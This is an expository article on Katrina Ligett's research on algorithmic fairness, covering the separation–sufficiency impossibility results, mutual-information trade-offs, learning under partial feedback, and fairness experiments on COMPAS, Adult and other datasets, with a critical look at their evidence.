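# Katrina Ligett's research on algorithmic fairness and its limits

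## Ligett's approach and the fairness definitions it uses

Katrina Ligett is a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where she also directs the Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality. She received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2009 and taught at Caltech from 2011 to 2017. Most of the papers listed on Hebrew University's *Katrina Ligett* page concern data privacy and game theory. She has also done a smaller amount of work, all of it joint, on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Her first paper on the subject was *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (2017), with Yahav Bechavod. She then wrote *Access to Population-Level Signaling as a Source of Inequality* (2018) with Nicole Immorlica and Juba Ziani, and *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*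 (2019) with Bechavod, Aaron Roth, Bo Waggoner and Zhiwei Steven Wu. She wrote *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) with Etam Benger.

### What mathematics can settle

Benger and Ligett open the 2025 paper with questions that "cannot be addressed by math alone": whether fairness should count at all in a given setting, which criterion fits the law or people's ethics, and how much of one good thing a society should give up for another. In their view, theoretical computer science can find out which combinations of goals are possible and what trade-offs those require. Ligett had told the Simons Foundation much the same for *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021): "Let me expose the trade-offs so decision-makers are aware of them."

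The earlier papers mostly keep to this. Bechavod and colleagues impose equal error rates on a learning algorithm, but say they use the rule only as a standard example and do not claim it is always the right one.

The division is not perfectly clean, because researchers have to choose which definitions to prove theorems about. Benger and Ligett largely set aside the well-known independence criterion. They call it too restrictive and note that critics find it unfair where the groups really do differ in the outcome. That is partly an ethical judgment. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a review article by one of the researchers who proved the impossibility theorem described below, discusses a more basic objection, that data leave out intent, mitigating circumstances and access to opportunity, so any formula built on them is incomplete. The review answers that fairness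 measures can still work as diagnostic tests that catch bad behaviour, even if passing them does not certify that a system is fair.

### The definitions, for a bank that lends

A bank deciding whether to grant loans has some data, X, on each applicant, such as income and past debts. The *true label*, Y, is whether the applicant would repay (positive) or default (negative), which the bank wants to predict. A *predictor* is a rule that turns X into an output R, which may be a yes/no decision or a score such as "85% likely to repay". The *protected attribute*, A, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups whose treatment is being compared. X may or may not include A. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who would repay.

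A bank that uses a yes/no predictor to decide on loans can err by approving someone who then defaults (a false positive) or by refusing someone who would have repaid (a false negative). The *false positive rate* is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves. The *false negative rate* is the share of would-be repayers whom it refuses. To compute these rates, one first groups people by whether they would repay and then counts the bank's errors in each group.

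*Independence* requires R to be statistically independent of A. For yes/no decisions, this means the bank approves the same share of each group, whatever the base rates are. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to hiring or admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

*Separation* requires R to be independent of A among people with the same Y. Loan applicants who would repay then have the same chance of approval in every group, and the same holds for those who would default. For yes/no decisions, this means that false positive rates and false negative rates are equal across groups. Much of the literature calls separation "equalized odds".

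*Sufficiency* reverses the conditioning, requiring Y to be independent of A among people given the same R. For the bank's yes/no decisions, this means that the share of approved applicants who repay (the *positive predictive value*) must be the same in each group, and so must the share of refused applicants who would have repaid (the *false omission rate*). For scores, a closely related criterion is calibration within groups, which requires that 85% of the people scored at 85% repay in each group. Sufficiency is slightly weaker, because a score of 85% could correspond to a 70% chance of repayment, as long as it did so in every group.

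The case for separation is clearest from the applicant's side, because someone who would have repaid can fairly object if her group made a refusal more likely. Sufficiency matters more to whoever reads the output. If an approval meant different things in different groups, a loan officer would have a reason to look at the applicant's group as well as the decision.

*Post-processing* means computing a new output from an existing predictor's output, without going back to the full data. Examples include approving everyone with a credit score above 70, setting a different cut-off for each group, and flipping some decisions at random to even out the error rates. Post-processing is attractive because it requires no retraining, but it can undo a property that the original predictor had. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but approved applicants mostly score around 95 in one group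 and around 75 in the other. An approved applicant then has about a 95% chance of repaying in the first group and about a 75% chance in the second. Benger and Ligett start their 2026 paper from this problem.

### Why separation and sufficiency clash

Could the bank simply satisfy both? Here are two invented groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 50% and 32%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
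| Would repay | 500 | 320 |
| Would default | 500 | 680 |
| Approved | 500 | 200 |
| Approved who would repay | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Refused | 500 | 800 |
| Refused who would repay | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |

Sufficiency holds exactly, because in both groups an approved applicant has an 80% chance of repaying and a refused one has a 20% chance. But both kinds of error favour group 1. The bank refuses half of the group 2 applicants who would repay, but only a fifth of those in group 1. It also approves applicants who would default more than three times as often in group 1 as in group 2.

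Chouldechova's paper has an equation that explains the gap. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates. Then simply by counting people,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group 1 the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group 2 it is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.059. If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, at least one error rate must also differ. The exception is a PPV of exactly 100%, which the second half of sufficiency covers.

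If the bank instead gives group 2 the same error rates as group 1, 20% for good borrowers and 20% for bad ones, it approves 256 of the 320 good borrowers and 136 of the 680 bad ones. Separation holds, but only 65% of the approved applicants in group 2 repay, compared with 80% in group 1. Among refused applicants, about 11% in group 2 are good borrowers, compared with 20% in group 1.

A cleverer rule would not avoid this, because of Bayes' rule. Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment equal the group's base odds times the ratio of good borrowers' approval rate to bad borrowers' approval rate. Separation makes that ratio the same in both groups (here 80/20, or 4), so if the base odds differ, the odds among the approved differ too, and sufficiency fails. The same reasoning applies to refusals and to any other decision that both good and bad borrowers receive.

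In the yes/no case, both criteria can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect, meaning that everyone who receives the same decision has the same actual outcome. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both criteria, but a poorly designed predictor can still violate either one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for scores. Their conditions are calibration within groups, an equal average score across groups for people who are actually positive, and an equal average score across groups for people who are actually negative. Equal averages are a weaker requirement than full separation, so the impossibility result is stronger. The only exceptions are again equal base rates and perfect prediction. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores,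 including a loan officer's judgment. Like Chouldechova, Kleinberg and colleagues were responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, in which each side had relied on a different criterion. They did not recommend either criterion over the other.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the debate to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, which had already shown that several proposed definitions of a fair test could not hold together. They also restate that when base rates are unequal, a score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the true label, and no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. To see why the second pair conflicts, suppose a bank approves the same share of each group, and that the share who would repay is the same across groups among the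 approved and also among the refused. Then the same share of each group would repay overall, so the base rates would be equal.

"Incompatible" here means that both criteria cannot hold exactly, but the violation may be small. If group 2's base rate is 48% instead of 32%, and the 80% and 20% shares stay the same, its false positive rate is about 18% and its false negative rate about 22%, against 20% for each in group 1. Many people would accept that difference. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if their three conditions almost hold, then the base rates must be almost equal or the prediction almost perfect. Benger and Ligett's 2025 theorems address the separate question of how much of one criterion a predictor must give up to gain some of the other.

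The two exceptions also cover every case only for yes/no labels. Benger and Ligett (2025) give a counterexample with more labels, which can be adapted to lending. Let Y record which of three instalments a borrower pays, giving eight possible patterns. Members of one group pay each instalment independently with probability 1/2, and members of the other with probability 1/4. A predictor that outputs only the number of instalments paid satisfies separation, because Y determines that number regardless of group. It also satisfies sufficiency, because among people who pay exactly two, for example, the three possible patterns are equally likely in both groups. Both criteria therefore hold even though the base rates differ and the predictor does not recover Y. However, the predictor must get the number of payments exactly right, which no bank does. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and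 Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) shows that the criteria conflict again, roughly, whenever the groups differ in Y and at least one output can occur under every true label. Most error-prone predictors with a handful of outputs probably meet that second condition, so the exception is narrow.

### Theorems, experiments, models and legal arguments

No real bank could fill in one row of the loan table, because a bank never learns how many of the people it refused would have repaid. This is called *partial feedback*, and Bechavod and colleagues (2019) prove what a learning algorithm can achieve under it. Such a theorem holds for every case that meets its assumptions, including predictors nobody has built yet. Whether a given bank meets those assumptions is an empirical question, and the size of the effect often is too.

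Bechavod and Ligett pointed out in 2017 that fairness could greatly reduce accuracy in theory but only slightly on real data, so they measured the loss on records from criminal justice, credit, lending and college admissions. Such experiments can show that a method works and how much accuracy it loses on those records. They cannot rule out a much larger loss on other data, and they treat the recorded labels as correct.

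Immorlica and colleagues use an economic model instead. Two populations are equally able, but one has a school that chooses its grades strategically and the other has a school that reports what it observes. In the model, adding a standardised test to narrow the gap between them can widen it when grades and tests are noisy. This refutes the claim that such a test always helps, but it doesn't show how often the test would widen the gap in actual admissions.

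Ligett's work with Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Alexandra Wood is legal argument. In a talk summarised on the Simons Foundation's *2023 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* page, Ligett presented their case that tools for controlling data and protecting privacy cannot by themselves address all the harms of data use, including discrimination. Such an argument can show that existing rules address the wrong problem. Its conclusion depends on how one reads the law and which harms one counts, so a lawyer who disagrees on either can reject it without making a mathematical error.

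## Theorems: what any predictor or learning algorithm can achieve

A bank whose applicant groups have unequal base rates cannot exactly satisfy both separation and sufficiency unless it predicts perfectly. In 2025, Benger and Ligett studied how close it can come to satisfying both. They replaced each all-or-nothing criterion with a number that is zero when the criterion holds and grows as the predictor departs from it.

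### Measuring how far a predictor misses

Their main yardstick is mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For variables U and V it is

I(U;V) = Σ P(u,v) log [ P(u,v) / (P(u)P(v)) ].

The fraction compares how often u and v occur together with how often they would if U and V were unrelated. If U and V are independent, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. Otherwise the sum is positive. The conditional version, I(U;V|W), does the same calculation among people who share a value of W and then averages over W.

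The *deviation from separation* is I(A;R|Y). In lending, this is how much a decision reveals about an applicant's group to someone who already knows whether she would repay. The *deviation from sufficiency* is I(A;Y|R), which in lending is how much whether she would repay reveals about her group to someone who already knows the decision.

A short argument links the two. Suppose someone is trying to guess A and will learn both R and Y. The total information she gets is the same whichever she learns first:

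I(A;R) + I(A;Y|R) = I(A;Y) + I(A;R|Y).

Rearranging gives

deviation from sufficiency = deviation from separation + I(A;Y) − I(A;R).

The term I(A;Y) depends only on the population, and it is zero only if the groups have equal base rates. The bank's choice of predictor affects only the other terms.

The invented loan applicants from the previous section illustrate the identity. With natural logarithms, I(A;Y) is 0.017 for those two groups. Under the rule where 80% of approved applicants repay in each group, I(A;R) is 0.051, so the deviation from sufficiency is zero and the deviation from separation is 0.034. Under the rule with 20% error rates in both groups, I(A;R) is 0.006, so the deviation from separation is zero and the deviation from sufficiency is 0.011.

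### The trade-off curve

For each level of deviation from separation, Benger and Ligett look for the smallest deviation from sufficiency that any predictor using X can reach. They prove that the curve formed by these values is convex.

A bank can mix any two predictors by tossing a coin, possibly a biased one, for each applicant and recording which predictor the coin picked along with its output. Both deviations of the mixture are then weighted averages of the two predictors' deviations. So if two points are achievable, every point on the straight line between them is achievable too.

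Two predictors are always available. One gives everybody the same output, which satisfies separation trivially and leaves a deviation from sufficiency of I(A;Y). The other outputs all of X. If X contains all the information A gives about Y, as it must when A is one of the recorded features, this output satisfies sufficiency, so the curve reaches zero at its right-hand end. Because the curve is convex and cannot go below zero, it never rises before that point.

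Benger and Ligett simulated three small populations, A0, A1 and A2, in which X takes four values and Y and A take two each. They drew 10,000 random predictors for each population. Their mutual-information values are:

| | A0 | A1 | A2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the data reveal about group, I(A;X) | 0.393 | 0.152 | 0.035 |
| What the true label reveals about group, I(A;Y) | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
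| Deviation from separation if R is all of X | 0.338 | 0.177 | 0.066 |
| Deviation from sufficiency if R is all of X | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.074 |

In case A0, A adds no information about Y beyond what is in the data. Plotting deviation from separation against deviation from sufficiency puts the constant predictor at (0, 0.055) and full use of the data at (0.338, 0). The curve lies on or below the line between these points. A bank that starts from full use of the data and accepts a deviation from sufficiency of 0.01 can therefore cut its deviation from separation by at least 0.06.

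The two numbers do not measure harm in a common unit, so the trade is not necessarily as good as it looks. The mixture on the straight line also gets its gain by ignoring X for some applicants, which makes it a worse predictor.

In case A1, the data X lack some of the information A carries about Y. Outputting all of X violates sufficiency, but some predictors still satisfy it, so a coarser output can be fairer by that criterion here.

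In case A2, no predictor satisfies sufficiency. Processing X cannot create information about A that X lacks, so I(A;R) is at most 0.035 for every predictor. By the identity, the deviation from sufficiency is therefore at least 0.044 − 0.035 = 0.009 plus the deviation from separation. A predictor that passes on all the data does worse on both criteria than one that treats everyone identically.

The distributions listed in the paper's appendix do not give these printed values. When the values are recomputed from that list, A2 still meets the condition for impossibility, by a wider margin.

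### Removing the protected attribute

In general, if I(A;X) is smaller than I(A;Y), no predictor built on X can satisfy sufficiency, even with a better model or a larger sample. To satisfy it, the output has to account for the whole association between group and repayment, so it must carry at least as much information about group as repayment does. A bank that deletes A from its records, perhaps for privacy reasons, may delete the information it needs to satisfy sufficiency.

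This particular condition would probably not often produce this result at a real bank. Postcodes, names and job histories can reveal a lot about an applicant's group, while the outcome reveals little about it when base rates differ only moderately. In the loan example, I(A;Y) was only 0.017. If postcode alone identified the group correctly 90% of the time, I(A;X) would be about 0.37, and the theorem would not apply.

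But sufficiency can be impossible even when the theorem's condition isn't met. Suppose postcode is the bank's only feature and doesn't help predict repayment once group is known. Within every postcode, 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2 would repay. Any output based on postcode then mixes people with those two repayment rates, so sufficiency fails unless postcode is a perfect proxy for group. A bank that doesn't meet the theorem's condition has therefore learned very little about whether sufficiency is possible.

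Another weakness, which Benger and Ligett acknowledge, is that the measures are averages, so small groups have little effect on them. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, its deviation from separation can't exceed 0.056, even if a bank refuses the entire group and approves everyone else. That is not far above the 0.034 in the loan example.

In *Beyond Impossibility* (2022), Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues instead used the largest gap in any group. For yes/no predictors, they proved a counterpart of Kleinberg and colleagues' result on criteria that almost hold. Their version has one more exception, a predictor that is nearly always wrong, because a predictor that always gives the wrong answer satisfies both criteria. Benger and Ligett object that using the largest gap can let rare cases dominate and distort the learning of a predictor.

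### The price in accuracy

Enforcing separation can also reduce performance, which Benger and Ligett measure by I(R;Y), the information the output gives about the true label. They prove that the best achievable performance never falls as the permitted deviation from separation grows. It is also a concave function of that deviation, so each equal step towards exact separation lowers the best achievable performance by at least as much as the step before. This holds whether or not X contains all the information that A gives about Y.

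Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studied the same trade-off, also for continuous data, and showed that the curve may not be concave if the bank has to use deterministic predictors. Randomising between predictors makes the curve concave, and mixing just two is enough to get as close as one likes to any point on the improved curve.

Xu also found a condition under which the conflict is unavoidable. If the other features reveal nothing about group among people with the same true label, and every combination of group and label can occur, then no predictor that satisfies separation can outperform the best predictor that ignores group. Xu concedes that real features rarely meet this condition exactly.

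The theorems determine the shape of the curve but not its steepness, which Xu estimated by training models with a penalty on I(A;R|Y). On bank marketing records, performance dropped sharply as the violation approached zero, so allowing a very small violation recovered most of the loss. On the Adult income data and the COMPAS records, the decline was gentle.

### Passing a score on

Often one organisation computes a score and another uses it, perhaps after further processing. Benger and Ligett prove that such post-processing can never increase the deviation from separation but can permanently rule out sufficiency. Processing cannot increase the information the score R carries about group, so once that information, I(A;R), drops below I(A;Y), nobody working from R alone can restore sufficiency.

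The loan rule with equal error rates is already past that point, at 0.006 against 0.017. So a well-meaning vendor that enforces separation early can take the choice away from everyone downstream, and may also discard information about repayment that they cannot recover.

The 2025 theorems prove that good predictors exist but give no efficient way to find them. In 2026, Benger and Ligett partly filled this gap with an algorithm for yes/no decisions that must satisfy sufficiency exactly. The algorithm starts from a score that takes finitely many values and is calibrated in each group. It also uses group membership as an input, which is why the earlier impossibility result does not apply.

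The method uses two observations. First, once the bank fixes the share of approved applicants who repay and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, each group's base rate determines its approval rate. In the loan example, if those shares are 80% and 20%, the bank must approve half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2. Second, at a given approval rate, the bank does best by approving the highest scores first, tossing a coin at the cut-off if necessary. This shows which pairs of shares are possible in each group. The algorithm traces the edge of the region of pairs that are possible in both groups and picks the best pair there. It can also pick the pair that comes closest to separation.

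If the scores are more informative in one group, the bank may have to add randomness to its decisions, approving some lower-scoring members of that group in place of higher-scoring ones, which a loan applicant might object to.

### Learning when refused applicants never reveal the answer

All of this assumes that the bank knows how X, A and Y are related in the population. In practice it has to learn this from past loans, and it gets no feedback on the applicants it turned down. If it used to demand very high incomes from one group, its records contain nothing about that group's ordinary earners. A rule trained to be fair on those records can be badly unfair to the people who apply.

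Records that cover only approved applicants can completely hide a gap between groups in approval rates for good borrowers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured from such records is always zero. Everyone in the sample was approved, so the rate is 100% in both groups.

Bechavod and colleagues designed an algorithm for this setting in 2019. Applicants arrive one at a time from a fixed but unknown population. With high probability, the gap between the groups' false positive rates must stay below a permitted level at every single decision, including the early ones when the algorithm knows almost nothing. (The same method works for false negative rates.)

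The algorithm begins by accepting everyone. This yields unbiased data and is fair by the chosen definition, since both groups have a false positive rate of 100%. The algorithm uses these data to certify rules, and random mixtures of two rules, as nearly fair. From then on it chooses only among the certified options, balancing those that have performed well so far against those whose performance is still uncertain.

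To achieve this, the bank accepts some *regret*, which is the number of extra errors it makes compared with the best rule that meets a slightly stricter fairness limit. Over T decisions, the algorithm can keep the additional gap to about T^(−α) while making about T^(2α) extra errors, for any α between 1/4 and 1/2. For 1,000,000 decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, an additional gap of about 0.03 means about 1,000 extra errors, and one of 0.01 means about 10,000. Halving the gap quadruples the extra errors. The same relation holds in sampling, where n observations estimate a rate to within roughly 1/√n.

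Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. They construct two almost identical populations and two rules that each err about a quarter of the time, with a different rule being fair in each population. If the permitted gap is γ, an algorithm needs on the order of 1/γ² observations to tell the populations apart. Until then, a fair algorithm cannot rely on either rule, so it must often accept everyone or refuse everyone and be wrong half the time.

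These results describe how the number of extra errors grows, and a bank should not use them to estimate how many to expect. One lemma behind the upper bound has a constant of 1,000 multiplied by a logarithm. At a million decisions, it allows more than 30 extra errors per decision, when there can be at most one. Even with the smallest set of rules the theorem permits, the lemma's bound is informative only after more than three billion decisions. The lower bound has a similar problem, because at a gap of 0.01 the period of forced errors in the proof lasts less than one decision. The algorithm may well make far fewer errors than the upper bound allows, but the proof does not show this.

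The opening phase is a more practical obstacle. A lender of very small sums might accept 1,000 applicants without screening them, but a court could not release every defendant to find out who reoffends.

Later papers change other parts of the set-up. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) replaces equal error rates between groups with individual fairness, which compares the treatment of particular people. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi and colleagues drop the assumption that the population stays the same, since a refusal can damage someone's finances and change her next application. They fill in the missing labels with predictions and limit how far errors in those predictions can distort the measured gap. In partly simulated populations, their algorithm was about as fair and profitable as one that had every label.

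The obvious shortcut of retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a badly wrong model, even when the population never changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which everyone would repay, but only 10% of people have a certain feature. A model that gives the feature any positive weight accepts only that 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to the maximum allowed. If the model had been trained on everyone's labels, the weight would have been zero.

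Their remedy is to train the model against the worst case within known limits on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. This bounds how far the model can be from the one that full information would produce, and in a lending simulation with a fairness penalty the two were close. The guarantee weakens as the limits widen, though, and a bank that has never lent to people like those it refuses has little basis for setting them.

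## Experiments: equalising error rates on court, credit and admissions data

In 2017, Bechavod and Ligett trained classifiers on four public datasets with a penalty for unequal error rates, and concluded that fairness was often achievable "at nearly no cost to accuracy". The gaps in error rates shrank a lot, but on two of the datasets a large loss of accuracy was hardly possible. Later tests suggest that adjusting decision thresholds after training works at least as well as more elaborate methods.

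### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared these scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, counting a score of 5 or more as "high risk". Long (2020) reports in *Fairness in machine learning* that 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who were not rearrested (44.9%) had a high-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). Among those who were rearrested, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk score. ProPublica called the system biased against black people.

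The makers of COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had a point, but because police rearrested 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white ones, no imperfect score could satisfy both separation and sufficiency. Bechavod and Ligett took ProPublica's criterion and asked how much accuracy a classifier would lose by meeting it.

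### Penalising distance instead of errors

Ideally, training would minimise this quantity:

error rate + d₁ × (false positive gap) + d₂ × (false negative gap).

Each gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates. If d₁ and d₂ are both 1, a percentage point of either gap counts as much as a percentage point of error.

This is hard to minimise directly. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a person's features, θᵀx, and labels her positive if the sum is above zero. A tiny change in the weights θ usually changes nobody's label, so the gaps stay the same until someone crosses the boundary and a gap jumps. This leaves no slope for standard training methods to follow downhill. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, proved that the problem is computationally intractable in the worst case.

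Bechavod and Ligett therefore use distances instead of labels. The sum θᵀx is proportional to a person's distance from the decision boundary, and its sign shows which side she is on. For false positives, they average θᵀx over the true negatives in each group and penalise either the absolute value or the square of the difference between the two averages. For false negatives, they do the same with the true positives. Both versions of the penalty are convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights.

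Equal average distances do not guarantee equal error rates, however. Suppose four people whose true label is negative have signed distances of −1, −1, −1 and +3 in one group, and four in the other have −3, +1, +1 and +1. Both averages are zero, so the penalty is zero, but the false positive rates are 25% and 75%. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) illustrates the same weakness in a similar substitute for the gap in approval rates. But on COMPAS, the distance penalties and the actual gaps in error rates fell together.

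Bechavod and Ligett also use the real gaps to choose the penalty's weight. They start at zero, which is ordinary logistic regression, and raise the weight in steps. They pick the classifier with the lowest sum of error rate and real gaps on the training data, and only then measure it on test data. They report averages over five random splits, training on 70% of the COMPAS records and on 30% of each of the three larger datasets.

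### What the penalty achieved

On COMPAS, with 5,278 black and white defendants, both versions of the penalty nearly closed the gaps. These are the results when each method tried to equalise both error rates:

| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.672 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Squared penalty | 0.661 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Absolute-value penalty | 0.654 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
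| Covariance constraint | 0.661 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Reweighted errors | 0.660 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.645 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last three rows show rival methods. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, limit the covariance between group membership and misclassified people's distance from the decision boundary. Their simpler baseline changes the weight given to each group's errors during training. The separate thresholds for each group are a form of post-processing that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

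The squared penalty seems to offer the best compromise, but the comparison with rival methods is weak. Bechavod and Ligett copied the results for those methods from Zafar and colleagues, who had chosen the settings after seeing the test results. That should have made those methods look better, so it doesn't explain the penalty's lead. But the rival methods also started from a slightly different logistic regression, with no regularisation (the usual penalty on large weights).

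To compare methods at equal error-rate gaps, Bechavod and Ligett post-processed their penalised classifier until both gaps were 0.01. Its accuracy was 0.659, against 0.645 for the rival method with separate thresholds. When they trained on half the data instead of 70%, its accuracy was 0.655. They did not report results for post-processing their ordinary logistic regression, so the higher accuracy may come from a better starting model rather than from the penalty.

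It may also be partly due to chance. A COMPAS test set has about 1,580 people, so a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Averaging five overlapping splits only partly reduces this error. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns against this style of experiment. On COMPAS, averaging many models left a gap in false positive rates of only 1.8 to 3 percentage points, while single models had very different error rates.

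### Was fairness nearly free?

A classifier that gives everyone the more common label has no error-rate gaps between groups, and its accuracy equals the share of people who have that label. Any claim about how much accuracy is lost by equalising error rates has to be compared with that baseline.

| Dataset | Everyone alike | Ordinary regression | Squared penalty | False positive gap | False negative gap |
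| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | about 0.53 | 0.672 | 0.661 | 0.20 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.03 |
| Adult (income over $50,000) | about 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.08 → 0.00 | 0.39 → 0.09 |
| Loan default | about 0.78 | 0.807 | 0.806 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Law school (passing the bar) | about 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.16 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.00 |

The law school result is almost no help in judging how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier fair. About 95% of the students passed, so predicting that everyone passes would also remove both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. The penalised classifier may be passing nearly everyone. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used another set of law school records and chose thresholds that gave passes and fails equal importance. Equalising predicted pass rates then lowered the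 accuracy of logistic regression by 0.148, from 0.913. Part of that drop comes from no longer aiming for plain accuracy, but it shows how poorly plain accuracy can measure the effect of a fairness constraint when one class is so large.

On Adult, a set of 1994 US census records with gender as the protected attribute, ordinary regression beats the trivial classifier by only about five percentage points. The squared penalty loses a third of that advantage and leaves a false negative gap of 0.09. The absolute-value penalty cuts the gap to 0.04 but loses half the advantage.

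The loan default data, from Taiwanese credit card users, had small gaps to begin with. Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, similarly found that fairness penalties made no significant difference at any weight on German lending records. This is probably because the average member of each group would have received the same decision anyway.

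COMPAS is therefore the best support for the claim. The classifier kept about 13 of its 14 percentage points of advantage on that data, while both error-rate gaps nearly vanished.

COMPAS is also a poor dataset. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, so the data contain too many reoffenders. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises further criticisms, including racial bias in the features and the lack of any reliable record of who reoffended. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) relays advice not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods. In Adult, the label is an arbitrary income cut-off on which no real decision depended. Narla replaced Adult with newer census data because of published criticism.

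Bechavod and Ligett's tables also report only gaps, not the error rates. A gap of 0.02 could mean false positive rates of 20% and 22%, or of 60% and 62%. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, closed the false positive gap on COMPAS data by deliberately blurring black defendants' risk scores. The rates became equal only when those scores were barely better than guessing, so a court using them would choose which of these defendants to detain largely by chance. Without the error rates, a reader cannot tell how much of a reduction in the gap comes from making more errors on the better-treated group.

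Another drawback is that the method uses the protected attribute as an input, so two defendants with the same record but different races can receive different labels. Zafar and colleagues point out that privacy concerns or disparate treatment law, which forbids treating people differently because of such attributes, may rule this out. They were criticising separate thresholds, but the objection applies equally to the penalty as tested.

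### Correcting the scores after training

Bechavod and Ligett had a theoretical reason to build fairness into training. They adapted an example from Woodworth and colleagues in which post-processing fails completely. In the example, half the people have a positive true label. The protected attribute A matches the true label 90% of the time, and one other feature matches it 80% of the time. A and the other feature are independent given the label.

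The most accurate yes/no rule uses A alone and is wrong 10% of the time. It is also as unfair as possible, because it labels everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative. A rule that uses only the other feature is wrong 20% of the time but has the same error rates in both groups.

Someone repairing the first rule using only its decisions and A cannot tell a group's true positives from its true negatives, because everyone in the group has the same decision. They can only choose what share of each group to label positive, and equal error rates require the same share in both groups. The resulting rule is wrong half the time. Training with the penalty finds the fair rule, which has 20% error.

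But the failure comes from throwing away the score. The probability of a positive label depends on both features:

| | Other feature positive | Other feature negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A = 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group A = 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second labels people positive exactly when the other feature is positive, which is the fair rule again, with an error of 20%. Logistic regression would learn these scores from enough data, because in this example each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. The separate thresholds in the COMPAS comparison were also applied to scores, so the toy example gives no reason to reject them.

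Woodworth and colleagues make this distinction themselves. Post-processing is optimal if it starts from the best possible probability scores, but it can fail if the model is too restricted to learn them, for example if it is allowed only one feature and picks A. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested group-specific thresholds with 11,000 models on six datasets, five from a US census survey and one on medical spending. For each census task they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. They then took the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and set a threshold for each group to reach each level of error-rate gap. At every level, this matched or beat all the other models, within sampling error. The failures that Woodworth and colleagues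 had constructed did not appear.

Cruz and Hardt blame earlier results on two mistakes. Researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, and they required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly while allowing other methods to leave some difference. To correct the first mistake, Cruz and Hardt take a model trained for fairness and reset its thresholds for accuracy alone, which shows how good its scores are. Both criticisms apply to the COMPAS comparison in Bechavod and Ligett, although their extra post-processing step dealt with the second.

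Cruz and Hardt did not test the 2017 distance penalty. Hardt had co-invented post-processing, but their code and results are public, so others can check them. On three of the five census tasks, a model that used a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Such methods can therefore still help by producing better scores, to which one then applies thresholds.

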